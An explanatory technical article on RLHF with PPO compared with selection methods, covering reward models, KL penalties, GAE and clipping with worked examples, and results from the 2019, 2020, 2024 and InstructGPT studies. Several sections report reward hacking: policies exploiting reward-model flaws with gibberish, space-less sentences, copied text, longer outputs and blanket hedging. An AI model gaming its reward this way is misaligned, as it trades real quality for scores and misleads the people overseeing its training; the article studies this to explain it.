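# PPO fine-tuning of language models against learned rewards, compared with selecting and reweighting samples

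## Training a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its output. People compare responses from the model, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model to make its responses score higher. The method suits tasks where people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one, such as summarising an article or holding a conversation.

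One way to train a language model against a learned reward is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of each token in a response according to how well the response scored. The main alternative is to sample several responses from the model, keep or up-weight those with high scores, and train the model on them as ordinary text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) holds that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler methods of this kind, but concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify.

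In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Schulman and colleagues published PPO the same year. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two methods and applied them to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

### Tokens, responses and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. GPT-2, the model in the 2019 experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. For a response of a hundred tokens the product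 is tiny, so people normally work with logarithms in practice, which turn the product into a sum.

Reinforcement learning calls a distribution over actions a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(*y*|*x*) over responses *y* to a prompt *x*.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy on prompts paired with responses that developers want it to imitate. Training raises the log probability of each response token, and the loss excludes prompt tokens. Because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, the other candidate tokens become slightly less likely. SFT raises the probability of every response in the training set, whether it is excellent or mediocre, so developers can discourage a response only by leaving it out and training on something else.

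### The reward model

A reward model usually starts life as a copy of the language model. Its builders add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), and train it on pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which treats each response as having a single underlying strength and each human choice as a noisy reading of it. The probability that a person prefers one response to another then depends only on the gap between their scores, passed through the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is

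$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower, which leads to a larger update toward reversing the order.

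Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions of which response a labeller will choose, so the scores have no natural zero. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model. They also asked labellers to choose among four responses, where most later work uses two, to get more judgments from each reading of a prompt. The formula for two responses extends directly to four. The predicted probability of each choice is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores.

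The 2019 experiments used comparisons between responses, although marks out of ten would carry more information. An earlier version used marks from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted during training as the responses they saw changed. Comparisons are also noisy. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four responses, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A reward model trained on such judgements outputs a single number that doesn't show this disagreement.

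A learned reward is useful in practice because it can score new samples without further human labelling. In the 2019 style experiments, 5,000 human choices supported training runs of two million sampled continuations, or 400 scored continuations for each human judgement.

### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score highly on average. Developers add a second term, which holds the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

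$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reward term is an expectation over prompts from a training set and responses sampled from the policy, so it measures the model's typical output rather than its best.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the log of each response's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy gives a response 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it, the log ratio is about 3 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.3. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

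The penalty is small for a policy that drops many of the reference model's responses, but large for one that concentrates on responses the reference model rarely gives. A policy that dropped responses making up half of the reference model's probability, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats. A policy that always wrote one response to which the reference model gave a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

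Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained only on comparisons between responses of a certain kind and its scores elsewhere are unreliable. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

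They also trained against a sentiment classifier with no penalty, which produced strings of disconnected words ("easily easily easily!") that the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving.

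A coding error during the same project reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The KL penalty preserves fluency but does not correct a wrong reward.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to meet it, raising β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time. Their target for cheerful continuations was 10 nats, or about 0.4 nats for each of the 24 tokens in a continuation.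 At that divergence, a typical token was about one and a half times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the web edition's chapter on these algorithms, that many projects that train models to reason now switch the penalty off. These projects mostly replace the learned reward with a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a known solution, so they have less reason to fear that a high score comes from a flaw in the scoring model.

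### Two families of method

In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses, or rollouts, to prompts from the training set, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy, which writes the next batch. Each token's adjustment depends on its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected at that point in the response. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. The expectation comes from another model, the value model or critic, which PPO trains to predict the reward still to come from each point. Clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far from its old value based on one batch.

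Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current version of the policy rather than an earlier version or another model. PPO is nearly on-policy. In the 2019 experiments, it made four passes over each batch before drawing a new one, so the samples were slightly out of date by the later passes. Clipping is partly meant to make training on such samples safe.

Selection and reweighting methods separate generation, scoring and training. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them all, and developers then run supervised fine-tuning on the better ones. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and complains that few of the settings are documented. Developers can keep the top response to each prompt or the top scorers across the whole set. The second rule favors prompts whose responses get high scores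 from the reward model. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the five best overall takes two responses to one prompt and none to another, whose best response scored only 0.6.

Fine-tuning on the selected responses is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A softer variant, reward weighting, keeps every sample and weights it by a function of its reward. Best-of-*n* is a borderline case because it involves no training. It samples *n* responses to each query and returns the one with the highest reward, so every new query requires generating *n* responses. Researchers still compare trained policies with it, because the responses it returns follow their own distribution, whose KL divergence from the original model can be measured.

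PPO and selection differ in several ways at once. PPO makes poor responses less likely, while selection discards them. PPO can also treat the tokens of one response differently, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token, including those in a bad sentence of a good answer. PPO draws fresh samples throughout training, while selection may use one large batch or a few. PPO needs four models at once (policy, reference, reward and value) and trains two of them, while a selection pipeline can generate, score and fine-tune as separate jobs.

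Some evidence indicates which of these matter, at least for how much a model forgets. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning on outside examples does. They tested two possible reasons: reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, and it makes bad responses less likely. The first accounted for the difference, and the second had no discernible effect. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains on the model's own samples, so it may share much of the benefit as long as those samples come from a recent version of the model. The finding does not show which method reaches a higher reward.

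### The experiments of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, the model continued excerpts from novels, and labellers favoured continuations that were cheerful or, in a separate run, vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 brought no clear gain. Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained against the classifier of product reviews, by 77% to 23%, which is a fair reason to ask people about the task itself instead of using an existing classifier.

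In a side experiment with a smaller model and the review classifier as a known reward, the researchers estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. They did this without reinforcement learning, by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by an exponential function of its reward. PPO fell well short of this ceiling after two million continuations, but largely closed the gap with more training. PPO reached still higher rewards at larger divergences, where this reweighting would have needed too many samples because the original model rarely produces responses typical of a policy that far away.

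Summarisation went less well, for reasons that had little to do with PPO. The researchers used 60,000 human choices for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a supervised baseline 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 96% and 84% of the time, which made the researchers suspicious. The trained models had copied 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news whole from the source. A baseline that returned the first three sentences of the text did slightly better with labellers than the trained models.

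Copying does help keep summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the trained model made only claims that the article supported, against 19 from the supervised baseline. On Reddit posts the counts were 26 and 8. But they concluded that many labellers had been checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the reward model had learned this shortcut.

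The way the researchers collected data made this harder to catch. They gathered new comparisons on the policy's latest responses throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times, to keep it accurate as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained against a reward model fitted once, for roughly two articles in three, though the researchers warned that chance variation between runs might explain much of the gap. Collecting data during training also made the system difficult to debug and left little time to notice a careless labeller before the data was used. In future work, they planned to collect comparisons in large batches and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained against it.

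## The summarisation experiments and one PPO update step by step

An OpenAI team that included several of the 2019 researchers tried summarisation again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They kept PPO and the KL penalty but changed how they collected human judgements. They sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and trained each new reward model on everything collected so far. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a test set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

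The policy had to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset in which each writer had included a short summary of their own post. The team avoided training on news articles, where labellers preferred the first three sentences even to the reference summaries. Copying did badly on Reddit posts. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, a narrow sample of what people summarise.

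Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a PPO-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. A PPO-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached roughly 70%, but its summaries were longer, and labellers liked longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced its rate to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

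The 6.7B model also did well on news articles, though it had trained only on Reddit posts. Labellers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries averaged 5.4, with summaries nearly twice as long.

The comparison with supervised training was uneven, because the supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, while the reward model drew on thousands of hours of labellers' work. Labellers could have spent those hours writing good summaries for supervised training, but the team judged that baseline too expensive. The experiment shows that human feedback and PPO together beat imitation of existing text, but not how much of the gain came from PPO and how much from the extra human data.

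### Four models in memory

PPO holds the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model in memory at once, but trains only the policy and the value model. In these experiments, all four came from one model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The value model started as a copy of the reward model.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value predictions. Stiennon and colleagues compared this design with separate networks, which reached a higher reward. In a shared network, the value model's early updates can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

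Separate networks take more memory. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole experiment with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. For their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, they had to move the reference and reward models from GPU memory to main memory. Training is also slow. OpenAI's policy with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days.

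### Sampling and scoring

An update begins with a batch of posts, 512 for OpenAI's smaller policy and 256 for the larger. The policy samples one summary of each post. The reward model then takes the post and summary together as input and outputs a number at every token, but only the number at the last token is used. The last token is the end-of-text token, a special marker that ends a response.

Reward-model training adjusts the output only at the end-of-text token, so nothing ties the outputs at earlier tokens to quality, and they aren't partial grades. Huang and colleagues print a 1B reward model's outputs along one summary. The outputs start at −4.87, stay negative for almost the whole text and reach 0.65, the summary's score, at the end-of-text token.

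The KL penalty comes next. Stiennon and colleagues define the reward for a whole response as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Because log probabilities add up over tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token. Each token *t* receives

$$r_t = -\beta \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where *y*₍<t₎ stands for the tokens already written. The last token also receives the reward model's score. If the policy has made a token less probable than it was under the reference model, the bracket is negative and the charge becomes a small credit.

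Suppose that a response has three tokens, that β is 0.1, and that the tokens' log probabilities are higher under the policy than under the reference by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The tokens are then about 1.65, 1.22 and 1.35 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Multiplying each gap by β gives penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. If the reward model gives the response a score of 1.0, which is added at the last token, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.02 and 0.97. They add up to 0.90, which matches the formula for the whole response.

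### From rewards to advantages

Nearly all the reward arrives at the last token, but PPO has to decide how much to change the probability of every token. The value model helps to spread the credit. Let *V*(*s*ₜ) be its prediction of the remaining reward just before token *t*, when *s*ₜ consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The temporal-difference error compares successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

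*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, uses this form. The discount γ shrinks later rewards. RLHF sets it to 1 because, as Lambert explains, the whole response is being optimised. No reward remains after the end-of-text token, so the next value is 0.

In the example, suppose the value model's three predictions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The first token has a KL penalty of 0.05, and the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the error is −0.05 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05. For the second token, the error is −0.02 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.18. The third token's reward is 0.97 and the value model predicted 0.7, so the error is 0.27.

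PPO could use these errors directly as advantages. Each token's credit would then depend on the value model's prediction at the next position, and a wrong value model would push the policy in a wrong direction. PPO could instead take all the reward that actually followed a token and subtract the prediction made before that token, which gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.27. Subtracting a prediction based only on the text so far doesn't change the average direction of the update, even if the prediction is poor. But this estimate is noisy, because it credits the first token with everything that happened to come after it.

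Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between the two. It comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who developed it for simulated walking robots. The 2017 paper adopted it for PPO in this form:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

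The sum runs to the end of the response. With λ = 0, the advantage is only the token's own error, and with λ = 1 it is the full later reward minus the prediction. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. The advantages are easiest to calculate from the last token backwards. The third is 0.270, the second is 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.270 = 0.437, and the first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.437 = 0.465.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (end of text) |
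|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability gap to the reference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| KL charge | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reward | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Value prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Advantage | 0.465 | 0.437 | 0.270 |

The 2015 paper derives the GAE formula as a weighted average of several estimates of a token's advantage. For the first token, looking one token ahead and using the value model's estimate for the rest gives 0.05. Looking two tokens ahead gives 0.23, and looking to the end gives 0.50. At λ = 0.95, the weights on these estimates are 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%, and the average is again 0.465.

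All three advantages are positive because the response did better than the value model had predicted. The first token has the smallest error but the largest advantage, because its advantage includes 95% of the second token's. But in a 48-token summary, only 9% of the last token's error (0.95 to the power of 47) is included in the first token's advantage. The longer the response, the more the early tokens' advantages depend on the value model's accuracy. The value model's errors bias the advantages, and Schulman and colleagues considered such bias worse than noise because collecting more samples reduces noise but not bias.

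### The probability ratio and the clip

The simplest way to use an advantage is the basic policy gradient. It changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes token *y*ₜ more probable, and the advantage sets the size and sign of the step. Supervised fine-tuning on the same response would use the same gradient with an advantage of 1 at every token.

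This formula holds only for samples from the current policy, and a batch is slightly out of date after the first step. Generating a new batch for every step would be expensive, so PPO corrects for the mismatch with a ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Both π_old and the reference model are earlier versions of the policy, but PPO replaces π_old after every batch and keeps the reference model fixed for the whole run. At the start of each batch, the ratio ρₜ is 1 for every token, so the gradient of ρₜ multiplied by the advantage equals the basic policy gradient.

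If PPO simply maximised the ratio times the advantage, it could keep pushing a token's probability up for as long as it trained on the batch. Schulman and colleagues removed the incentive with the clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests ε = 0.2, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

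Suppose that after two passes over the batch the second token's ratio has reached 1.3, meaning PPO has made it 30% more probable. Its advantage is 0.437, so the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.437 = 0.568 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.437 = 0.524. The objective takes the smaller, 0.524. Small changes in the ratio don't change this value, so the gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. PPO won't push its probability any higher until a new batch.

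Now suppose that the same token had an advantage of −0.437. The unclipped term is −0.567 and the clipped term is −0.524. The smaller is −0.567, which depends on the ratio, so the gradient still flows and lowers the token's probability. This is desirable because a token with a negative advantage should have become less probable, and this one has become 30% more probable. That can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that makes one token more probable often raises the probability of others. If the clip removed the gradient here too, PPO could not correct the mistake on this batch.

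The pattern reverses at the lower boundary. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8, while a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient at any ratio below 1. At both boundaries, PPO ignores large changes that would improve the objective but counts those that make it worse. The clip puts no hard limit on the ratio, because updates from other tokens can still move it further.

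The evidence for clipping in the 2017 paper comes from seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82 at a setting of 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mostly because training left the policy far worse than random on one task. The main alternative to clipping, a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous batch's policy, reached 0.74 at best. The networks in this test had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results are weak evidence for any particular setting in a language model.

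### Fitting the value model

The value model learns from the same batch, with a squared-error loss:

$$L^{\text{VF}} = \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2$$

The usual target is the old prediction plus the advantage. In the example the targets are 0.865, 0.937 and 0.970, so training raises all three predictions, the first one most. If a similar summary later gets the same score, the predictions will be closer to that score and the advantages will be smaller.

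Schulman and colleagues combine everything in one objective, which PPO maximises:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S\big]$$

The last term, *S*, is an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL penalty does this in their setup. Huang and colleagues set *c*₁ to 0.1 and clipped the value loss, so that moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its old value doesn't reduce the loss further. In this batch, raising the first token's prediction from 0.4 towards 0.865 reduces the loss only until the prediction reaches 0.6.

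Both projects made four passes over each batch, as in 2019, and trained on a million summaries. With 512 summaries in a batch and one update per pass, as in the reproduction, that comes to about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

### Details that decide whether it works

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, most of which a reader couldn't guess from the equations. They trained Pythia models, which are openly available language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO at every size, whereas OpenAI had set the rate separately for each stage and model size.

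PPO training runs with dropout turned off. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, so the same model would give the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratio would then differ from 1 before any training on the batch, and random noise would affect the clipping. The noise would also make the KL penalties unreliable.

Another concerns padding. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so programs fill out the shorter ones with a padding token, which the training loss ignores. Many programs use the end-of-text token for padding to avoid defining a new one, but then the loss also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token, and their trained models learned to end their summaries.

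A policy sometimes reaches the length limit without producing an end-of-text token, and the reward model has no meaningful score for such a response. The reproduction gives these responses a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did the same, since Ziegler and colleagues had followed a similar procedure in 2019. Both teams shifted the reward model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0, so a finished response usually scores higher than an unfinished one.

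However, a fixed score of −1 penalises unfinished summaries only if finished ones score higher. In one example from the reproduction, a supervised model's finished summary scored −3.4, so it would have received a higher score if it had been cut off. The PPO-trained model's summary of the same post scored 2.9, so −1 would have been a penalty in that case, as intended.

Because the value model is initialised from the reward model, its first predictions on an unfinished summary are the reward model's meaningless negative outputs, and it has to learn useful predictions during training. By the end, it works like a reward model that can score a summary at any point. Later researchers have tried other ways to initialise it, and some methods don't use a value model.

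The reproduction also rescales the advantages in each batch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the sign of a token's advantage depends on the batch average. If that average were 0.35, the third token of the worked example, with an advantage of 0.270, would have a negative advantage after rescaling. PPO would then lower the token's probability even though the response scored higher than the value model predicted. Rescaling the rewards in a similar way was less useful. Policies trained with rescaled rewards wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but did about as well as the other policies at any given length.

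In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues wrongly assumed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training for PPO. Generating a million summaries would then have meant summarising each post more than eight times. Stiennon and colleagues describe a larger set for reinforcement learning in an appendix, with 287,790 posts before they held some out, so OpenAI's policies summarised each post between three and four times. The set could be larger because PPO doesn't need reference summaries, so it could use posts whose own summaries were too short or too long for supervised training.

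Even so, the reproduction's 2.8B and 6.9B policies beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of comparisons with the reference summaries. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged the comparisons, so this figure isn't comparable with the 61% that human labellers gave OpenAI's 1.3B model. The winning policies were also at least twice as large as the one they beat. The result does establish that outsiders could get PPO to work, and that its results improved with model size, as OpenAI had reported. The PPO-trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries at every length.

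### Pushing the reward too far

Two of the four 1B runs failed. They finished at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. One of the policies wrote sentences without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

These runs succeeded by the measure PPO optimises. At the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs still reached a higher total reward than the healthy ones. Anyone choosing between the four runs by their reward curves would have picked the two bad ones. A policy can drift this far whenever the reward it gains from a flaw in the reward model outweighs the KL penalty.

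The 1B reward model was also the least accurate. It ranked the summary that labellers preferred higher in 63% of held-out comparisons, against 69% for the 6.9B model. Its rankings matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A weak reward model is plausibly easier for a policy to exploit, but two of the four 1B seeds trained normally, so chance also played a part.

Stiennon and colleagues had produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, lowering β to let each policy move further from the reference, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, higher predicted preference went with lower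 actual preference. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference wrote long, odd, low-quality summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

The team tested the reward models directly and found some flaws that a policy could exploit. They took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers weren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The 6.7B model usually scored the original higher, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

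Both reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B model scored the improved version higher 63% or 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is used, while people preferred it 76% of the time. PPO-trained policies then wrote longer summaries, though the labellers' own preference for length would have had the same effect.

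The 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model of that size, but on 62% of pairs from the PPO-trained model. Labellers also agreed with one another less often on the PPO-trained model's pairs, 60% of the time compared with 71%. The reward model's lower agreement may therefore be due as much to comparing good summaries that were close in quality as to any failure of the reward model.

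Overoptimisation can occur without PPO or a learned reward. The team also used best-of-*n* sampling to pick summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

The paper also compared PPO with best-of-*n* selection using the reward model. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model in KL divergence. The paper reports this in two sentences and does not publish the data. If the result holds, PPO's advantage over selection on this task was that it needed less compute at inference, since a trained policy needs to write only one summary for each post.

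## PPO in the first chat assistants, InstructGPT and Anthropic's model

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic extended PPO from summarising Reddit posts to answering open-ended requests. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a conversational assistant with up to 52 billion parameters (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Both teams followed the same steps as Stiennon and colleagues. They collected human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then fine-tuned the language model using PPO with a KL penalty.

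### Prompts and rankings for InstructGPT

OpenAI had to collect prompts because a general assistant has no dataset of posts to work through. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 direct instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on labellers' answers and put it on a public web page, the API Playground. The prompts people typed there became the main source for the later stages. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the final models on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used in training.

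For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and ranked responses to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. PPO used 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. Nearly half of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for original text, such as a story, and only 4% asked for a summary.

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step and averaging the loss over the pairs. This also took less compute, because the reward model processed each response only once.

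### One reward model for three sizes of policy

All the InstructGPT policies, from 1.3B to 175B parameters, were trained against the same 6B reward model. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. This also made it a poor starting point for the value model, which begins as a copy of the reward model. Using 175B models for both would have greatly increased the computation, and in preliminary experiments, 6B reward models produced equally strong policies.

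Sharing one reward model and one size of value model also made the policies easier to compare, since only the policy's size changed. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

The PPO settings were close to those for summarisation, with a clip of 0.2 and a β of 0.02. Training used 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass over each batch of 512, split into eight smaller batches, whereas earlier teams had made four. The 175B run, including the pretraining text described below, took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

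### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's responses to those of the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often each model's responses were preferred to those of a 175B supervised model. In the paper's best-known result, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3B parameters, scored higher on this measure than the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

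The result is better evidence about training on instructions than about PPO, because GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. Asked to write a story, it might produce a list of similar requests. The comparison with the 175B supervised model, which InstructGPT won 73% of the time, is more informative because that model had also learned from labellers' answers. But InstructGPT also learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, which the supervised model had used only indirectly, when the team picked its best checkpoint by reward. Ouyang and colleagues reported no baseline fine-tuned on the highest-scoring responses under the same reward model, which would have shown how much PPO added.

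Labellers who hadn't produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some faults probably came from the labelling. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the 175B model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The team had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general.

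### Benchmark losses and PPO-ptx

PPO also made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had done well. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models without this training. The scores below are for the 175B models, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

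| Model (175B) | SQuADv2 | DROP | French to English | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 | 79.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 74.1 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 75.9 |
| PPO-ptx | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 82.0 |

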